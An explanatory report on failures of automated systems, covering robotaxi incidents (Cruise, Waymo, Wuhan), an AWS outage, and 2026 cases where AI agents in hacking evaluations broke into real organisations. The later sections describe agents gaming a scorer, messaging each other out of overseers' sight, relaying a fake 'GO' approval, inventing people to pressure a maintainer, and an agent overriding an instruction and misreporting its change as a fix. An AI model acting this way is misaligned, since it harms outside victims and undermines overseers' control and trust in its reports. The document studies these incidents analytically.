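Cruise had a remote assistance team, but an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what its members saw that evening, so it is hard to know whether any of them had a real chance to stop the car. In Tempe, by contrast, the camera inside the vehicle recorded almost to the second where the operator was looking. A company that runs driverless cars needs an equally good record of what its remote staff saw and when, or nobody can judge afterwards whether they were a working safeguard.

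Cruise's dealings with regulators turned the accident into a crisis for the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one of the department's reasons was the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm found Cruise had intended to play the full video at its meetings with regulators, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Cruise sent the video in the following weeks. Its staff never told the regulators in words that the car had dragged the woman, because they preferred to rely on the video. The firm also found that Cruise showed the media an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting the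 blame to the other driver.

The law firm found no intentional deception. Cruise had commissioned the review, so that finding calls for more caution than the firm's criticisms, which went against Cruise's interests. As a result of the incident, the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

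A better model might have prevented the dragging by recognising that a person was under the car. A simpler rule might also have prevented it, such as requiring a car that may have hit a pedestrian to stay where it is until someone has checked underneath. Neither would have prevented the other driver's initial impact or changed what Cruise told its regulators. The regulators had to decide whether the rest of the fleet could stay on the road, and Cruise had left them to find the most important fact, the dragging, in a video.

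### Austin, 2025 and 2026

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this law, often by slowing or stopping correctly and then driving on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long contained a feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

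The feature had caused no such trouble before. It and the new prediction method were each sensible, but they were unsafe together. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still trigger a rule that its designers wrote for other situations.

Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 driving systems. Every car already had the new software, so no further repair was required. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

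The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). CBS News reported that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

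1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed, this time in the lane next to the Waymo.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

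Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The question had two parts, so the answer could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The lights may also be hard to recognise. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district had met in December to review data on bus light patterns.

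A better model could have prevented this violation too, because one that reliably recognised the signals would not have needed a person's help. However, the car had correctly stopped, and it drove on only after a remote worker gave the wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject a remote worker's answer, but it did not do so here. The company could require a second person to confirm any answer that sends a car past a stopped bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. Both would take time, and waiting unnecessarily would hold up traffic, but these delays seem acceptable given the risk to children boarding a bus.

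The preliminary report contains no evidence that the car moved off to avoid obstructing the bus, the fault Waymo had fixed in November. A repair can therefore work as designed and still leave another way for the same violation to happen.

### Repeated violations and the missing rate

The violations continued. By mid-January, Austin had counted 24, according to School Transportation News. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo said the recalled behaviour first appeared with the release it deployed widely in mid-September. Any Atlanta violations that occurred before the cars received that release must have had another cause.

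On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without being cited. The NTSB's investigation has so far produced only the preliminary report of 3 March 2026, which names no probable cause.

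It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo says it performs better around school buses, and points out that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the number fell. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling this would require knowing how many violations each group committed in Austin and how often each met a stopped school bus there. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country. Twenty-four violations would be alarming in a thousand encounters, but in a million they might be a better record than human drivers have.

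The counts also depend on how violations are detected. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, whereas the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. A city without bus cameras or witnesses could have just as many violations and report none.

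## Failures that spread through shared infrastructure

On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco after a problem at an electricity substation. Much of what is known about the cars' role comes from filings that Waymo and the city sent to the state regulator. Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city was arguing for them, so their figures need careful reading.

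### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

At 1:04 p.m. an electric arc started a fire in a substation at 8th and Mission Streets. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering study for the utility PG&E, concludes that an insulating board most likely failed, probably because of damp and dirt. The equipment had a heater to keep it dry, but it ran only when both circuit breakers in the compartment were open. One was closed, so the heater was probably off.

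More than 120,000 customers lost power at the peak. KTVU's *San Francisco power outage* puts the peak at about 4 p.m., when PG&E shut off power to make the site safe for firefighters. The shutoff presumably darkened more traffic signals. According to Local News Matters, PG&E took two hours to tell the city's emergency managers about the fire.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable difficulty with the dark signals in the first hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for human confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion, much like the hypothetical fleet in the earlier queue calculation.

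SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's emergency services as well, gives clock times for three incidents:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
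- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

The mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

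The backlog Waymo describes cannot explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. The city's dispatchers also began calling the hotline at about 3 p.m. Waymo may be right that most of its cars managed well during the afternoon, but one car still held up a fire crew.

The hotline was a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy, with 3,978 emergency calls that day compared with an average of 2,785. They had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

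Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its representatives said at a hearing in March that it had not done so earlier because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received most reports of obstructing cars between 6 and 8 p.m. A car without a passenger still has to drive to a depot or a parking space, and may pass through more dark traffic signals on the way. At 8:24 p.m. the co-chief executive told the mayor that every car had pulled over or was on its way back.

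Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is partly supported by Waymo's explanation, which was that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown, and the company was still adapting the procedure to the fleet's new size.

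### What each side counted

That day, 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area and stopped nearly twice each on average. Public accounts often mix up cars, stops and crossings. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar number, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

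| Figure | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7,000 | Waymo | Dark signals that its cars crossed on the Saturday |
| 829 | Waymo | Cars that spent any time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Waymo | Stops of at least two minutes in that area and period, in which a car could not proceed without outside help |
| At least 63 | SFCTA | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand |
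| 42 | SFMTA | Separate incidents with a known location that people reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight |

Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate. A car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then drove on may be counted as both a stop and a successful crossing. Some stops also had other causes, such as a congested merge. Waymo adds that it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received.

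Waymo stressed that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage doesn't show how long each stop lasted. A car that blocked a junction for two minutes would count the same as one that blocked it for fifty, as long as both eventually drove on by themselves. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The remaining 4% is about 63 stops, which fits the number of retrievals. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic, so retrieval is a poor measure of obstruction too. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, but the city's records contain at least four.

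The city recorded 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. The city acknowledges that the comparison with an ordinary Saturday cannot separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout. It also says that the large majority of the day's emergency calls were unrelated to automated vehicles.

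On 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to give the state regulator the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the number, but not the length and location of each stop. The city wants those details for disaster planning, since a few stops outside a fire station matter much more than many on quiet side streets.

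### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. According to The Standard, police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. They also said that passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected.

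The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but no one came. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reported that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The article does not name a source for this explanation. It puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100 and reports that several drivers could not avoid them and hit them from behind. These collisions are compatible with the police statement, since a collision need not injure anyone.

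Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although some of its cars had returned to Wuhan's suburbs in August. On the night of the failure, a customer service worker told one passenger that there was a network fault. In August the service added network failures and lost communication to the risks that passengers accept when they book. The list also includes hacking and power cuts, so it may just be a legal precaution that covers everything that could go wrong.

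If the press account is right, more remote staff would have helped little in Wuhan, because a lost connection can cut every car off at once from the people who might help. In San Francisco, the requests piled up over hours, and extra staff could have answered some of them.

### A cloud outage without learned AI

Shared infrastructure can fail in similar ways without machine learning. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in the conventional, rule-based automation of Amazon's cloud service in Northern Virginia disrupted many other companies' services. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

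AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company's own account, traces the outage to one address record. Programs that use DynamoDB, an Amazon database, first look up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. A component called the planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive the traffic. Three others, called enactors, copy the plans into the directory. They work independently so that the directory stays up to date if one of them fails. On the night of 19 October they interfered with each other:

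1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The planner wrote many newer plans in the meantime, and a second enactor quickly put the newest into force.
3. The slow enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced that plan with its own much older one.
4. The second enactor, tidying up, deleted plans that were many generations old. One of them was the plan now in force.

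This left the database with an empty address record, and the missing plan also kept the enactors from repairing it. Engineers had to restore the record by hand, which took until 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the fault began. Testing one enactor alone would not have revealed the fault.

Correcting the address did not end the outage. Another Amazon program manages the physical servers on which customers run their software. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary registration that it needs the database to renew. Many leases expired during the fault. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all, but each attempt took so long that it timed out, and the program then queued another.

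A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a queue can get stuck. Suppose 10,000 servers need a lease, the program handles 1,000 attempts a minute in order of arrival, and an attempt expires after five minutes. In the first five minutes, 5,000 servers get their leases. The other 5,000 attempts expire, and new ones join the queue behind them. The program then spends five minutes on the expired attempts, by which time the new ones have expired too. From then on it keeps processing 1,000 attempts a minute but grants no more leases. If only 5,000 servers had needed leases at the start, it would have finished in five minutes.

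A system like this can recover from many small disruptions and still not recover from a large one. Amazon had no established procedure for the situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

The recovery then caused more trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, stop using any server that fails a regular health check. New servers came into service before their network connections were ready, so checks sometimes failed even though the equipment was healthy. The automation kept removing working capacity and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks, so the automation removed even more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off part of this safeguard, and the connection errors stopped.

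### When every unit takes the safe course

A safeguard that is reasonable for one unit becomes a common-cause failure when a single event triggers it in every unit at once. For example, taking a faulty server out of use protects customers as long as enough good servers remain, and stopping a self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings protects the people nearby as long as traffic can get past. The designers of these safeguards may have assumed that few units would respond at the same time.

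Average reliability figures can hide this danger. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each is stopped and needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight cars are stopped, and the chance of finding 30 or more stopped at once is far below one in a million. If all 800 cars instead stop together 1% of the time, the average is still eight and each car's record is unchanged, but the entire fleet is stuck in the road for about 88 hours a year. Enough staff and tow trucks for 30 cars would easily handle the independent failures, but they would be almost no help when the whole fleet stops.

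Data centres' backup power could disrupt an electricity grid. Suppose a data centre switches to its own batteries whenever the grid voltage dips. This protects its computers and changes the total demand for electricity very little. If sixty large data centres in the same area all switch within a second, the grid suddenly has far more power than its remaining customers use, and its operators have to cut generation quickly, even though no data centre has malfunctioned.

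Engineers can limit how many units respond at once. After the October outage, Amazon announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail. It also planned to limit incoming work based on queue length and to test the recovery procedure at scale.

A robotaxi company can't copy the cap directly. Keeping a suspect server in use may cause a few connections to fail, but a car that can't tell whether a junction is clear shouldn't drive on just because fifty others have already stopped. The company has to act earlier, by reducing the number of cars on the road or the situations in which they need help.

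Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can account for the dark signals and send fewer requests. The regional mark is a sensible remedy, but every car in the area depends on it. If the company marked the wrong district, or failed to remove the mark after the power returned, many cars could misread their surroundings at the same time.

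### Stopping or going on

Some of the cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco could probably have crossed safely without waiting for an answer. William Riggs, an engineering professor who defended Waymo's performance, argued that letting them do so could have resolved the traffic jams. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, instead called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

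Whether a car should wait depends on how long the answer will take. Let *p* be the extra chance of a crash if the car crosses without confirmation, and let *C* be the harm of a crash, measured in minutes of blocked junction that would be equally bad. If the expected wait is *w* minutes, waiting is better when

*w* < *pC*.

Suppose that *p* is 1 in 100,000 and that a crash is as bad as a million blocked minutes. Then *pC* is 10, so the car should wait if it expects an answer within 10 minutes. It should wait on an ordinary day, when an answer takes 30 seconds, but go in the overloaded fleet from the earlier calculation, where the average wait was 28 minutes. A rule that always requires confirmation is therefore right on most days but wrong in a severe blackout, even if the car is equally unsure in both cases.

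In practice nobody knows these numbers well. A blackout may increase *p*, because streets are darker and other drivers are confused about whose turn it is. *C* is a value judgement, and the harm from a blocked minute ranges from almost none at an empty corner to a possible death if the car is blocking an ambulance. The car cannot always detect that an ambulance is coming.

Having a remote assistant confirm a crossing also removes only part of the risk. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus that was loading children. If assistants make more mistakes when hundreds of requests are waiting, their confirmations are less reliable when cars wait longest for them.

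A fleet that always goes ahead can also suffer a common-cause failure. If its shared software misjudges junctions where trams cross, the fleet would repeat the mistake across the city until somebody noticed. This could happen even when the average risk seems acceptable, such as 1 in 100,000 per crossing, which would produce an average of 0.07 crashes over 7,000 crossings.

Waiting somewhere else is often better than waiting in place or crossing. A car that is uncertain before it enters a junction can wait outside it, and one that has lost its connection can pull over if its sensors and steering still work. If the cars in Wuhan stopped only because they had lost contact with the cloud, many might have been able to leave the ring road before stopping. A draft Chinese standard would require automated cars to handle lost communication by themselves.

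The company can also withdraw cars before they get into difficulty. Waymo tracked the storm that flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and the flood disabled another, but far fewer cars were in trouble than in the blackout. However, the company can't prepare this way for a substation fire, because it can't be forecast like a storm.

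Koopman argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area after staff had asked for Waymo's procedures for major disruptions.

### How often, and compared with whom

These reconstructions show that a whole fleet can stop in traffic and, in San Francisco's case, roughly how it happened. Journalists and regulators look closely at an outage because it went badly, so these cases are little help in estimating how often to expect such failures. Waymo says its procedure worked in smaller outages but has not published a list of them, so no one outside the company can work out what share of outages led to trouble.

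Other mass stoppages have followed. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. An annual rate calculated from that evening and the blackout would be misleading, because they had different causes and the fleet and its software changed between them. The city's routine log of stalled cars is a better source for everyday stops, though a log of ordinary days may not contain any event this large.

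It is also unclear what would have happened if the robotaxis had been ordinary taxis with human drivers. People rarely stop at a dark signal and wait for permission to continue, and a police officer can wave them out of the way. But they enter junctions they can't clear, misjudge whose turn it is, and crash. The 829 cars would also still have been in traffic so badly snarled by the blackout that police had to direct it at junctions and the city advised residents to stay at home.

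Even the ambulance's 40-minute delay is hard to interpret on its own, because there is no count of ambulances that human drivers held up that evening. A fairer test would compare emergency response times during the same hours on streets with and without stalled robotaxis, adjusting for congestion on each street. The city has the dispatch times, but Waymo has kept the locations and durations of the stops confidential.

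## Incident reports: software agents on live networks

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The main accounts come from those who ran the agents: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

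Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack.

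The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, which ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products.

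OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Late that month, one team saw signs of both. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought the shared service down. The security team repaired it, but the people in charge did not know that agents had been using it to communicate, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

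Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined in.

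The intruders obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took control of a customer's application running on Modal, another cloud platform.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the hidden strings by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the strings, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

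The agents pooled their discoveries and achieved things that none could have achieved alone, much like the two agents that could leak a payroll file only by working together. Laboratory studies of interacting agents examine this kind of cooperation under controlled conditions. The agents on the live network also passed on false permissions. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone entitled to approve the attack had done so. Other agents refused to take part.

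### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine and was not testing its hacking ability. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

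Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and he made it public on 24 September.

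OpenAI recorded the incident 54 days after the intrusion and told the agency 29 days later. The government told the public 14 days after that. OpenAI accounts for most of the 97-day delay, and the agency's slow handling of its mailbox added a day and a half.

The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), this was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents had accessed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had enabled OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If so, much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

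### Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

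In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. A more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

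Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its July account. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It had since searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic also reported in September, but not in July, that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

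### Ten runs in 122

AISI detected its own incident in progress. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour of discovering the cause. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

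Ten in 122 is about 8%, but this average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A different mix of models in the same exercise would have produced a different percentage. The runs also influenced each other, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% for the underlying rate, which is too narrow given that influence.

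Nor does the figure carry over to ordinary use. AISI had told the agents to solve a hacking challenge, given them open internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible without going beyond its limits. The rate in ordinary use is an average over all the situations in which people use agents:

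*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … ,

where *w* is the share of tasks that occur in each situation and *r* with a subscript is the rate there. AISI's test estimates one of these rates, for a situation that is very rare outside laboratories. Suppose that one ordinary task in 100,000 resembled the test. That situation would then contribute about 0.8 incidents per million tasks, or about 80 in a service that handles a hundred million. The test gives no estimate for the other situations. The Medicare case suggests that not all of their rates are zero, although that agent also lacked the usual safeguards.

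The incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search found six incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, whether or not the model did, while AISI had deliberately given every agent access.

### An accident reported from ordinary work

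The evidence from everyday commercial work is weaker. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, head of the dating service Keeper, published a timeline of how Claude had changed the company's matching software. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) recounts the timeline.

According to Kozloski, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude in October to keep every preference that members had stated about a partner's looks, unless it made matches less accurate. Claude agreed. It had other agents do parts of the work, and within two hours they set aside preferences about ethnicity and skin tone as "protected" traits. Two days later, an agent reviewing the code wrote that a human should decide. The agent making the corrections deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as a fix.

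Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. Some lost unrelated wishes too, because the software discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. For example, a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both.

Kozloski calls this sabotage. Other developers were making the wider claim at the same time that Claude secretly sabotages work, which Anthropic rejects. Kozloski's evidence consists of redacted records and a summary by a Google model, which he had asked to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, a leading question. The rule also removed preferences about freckles because the matching software did not track them, which looks more like careless programming than ideology. If the timeline is accurate, the agents overrode an instruction, whatever the reason, and the people in charge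 did not find out for weeks.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | Intrusion | Discovery | Affected organisation told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced its agents' role on 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
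| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | By Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | By AISI, 28 July | Before publication | 4 August |

Intrusions were discovered soonest in the two cases where someone was monitoring the systems involved. Discovery took weeks or months when the operator had to search old records. Anthropic and AISI disclosed their incidents within about a week of finding them, whereas OpenAI took a month to tell Services Australia.

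OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

OpenAI and Anthropic had assumed that their tests were isolated. OpenAI had checked its barriers, but all its agents shared an internal service that had some internet access. A test of one agent would probably miss this kind of link between agents. Anthropic had also told its models that they were isolated, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools, and did not expect the agents to use it against real people.

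Permission was less clear than the operators thought. Anthropic's instructions did not state which systems a model could attack, and Opus 4.7 took its ability to reach a company as a sign that the company was part of the exercise. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The researcher who asked for figures on medical spending presumably never thought to forbid a break-in, and a human assistant would have understood a government agency's refusal as a limit.

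People also assumed that someone was watching the tests. OpenAI had tools that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since studied this incident closely and used what it learned to improve its monitoring.

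### Misaligned conduct or faulty set-up

These incidents may show agents behaving in ways their operators did not want. They may instead show that people put agents trained to attack things in badly built test environments, where the agents did roughly what they had been told. Anthropic leaned towards the second interpretation in July, when it called its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also describes a problem in the supply of evaluations, because all four cases came from tests built by the same firm.

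Experiments suggest that the set-up matters. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. When Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

But the model matters too. AISI gave seven models the same exercise, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, though some of the others may have behaved better only because they were less capable. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

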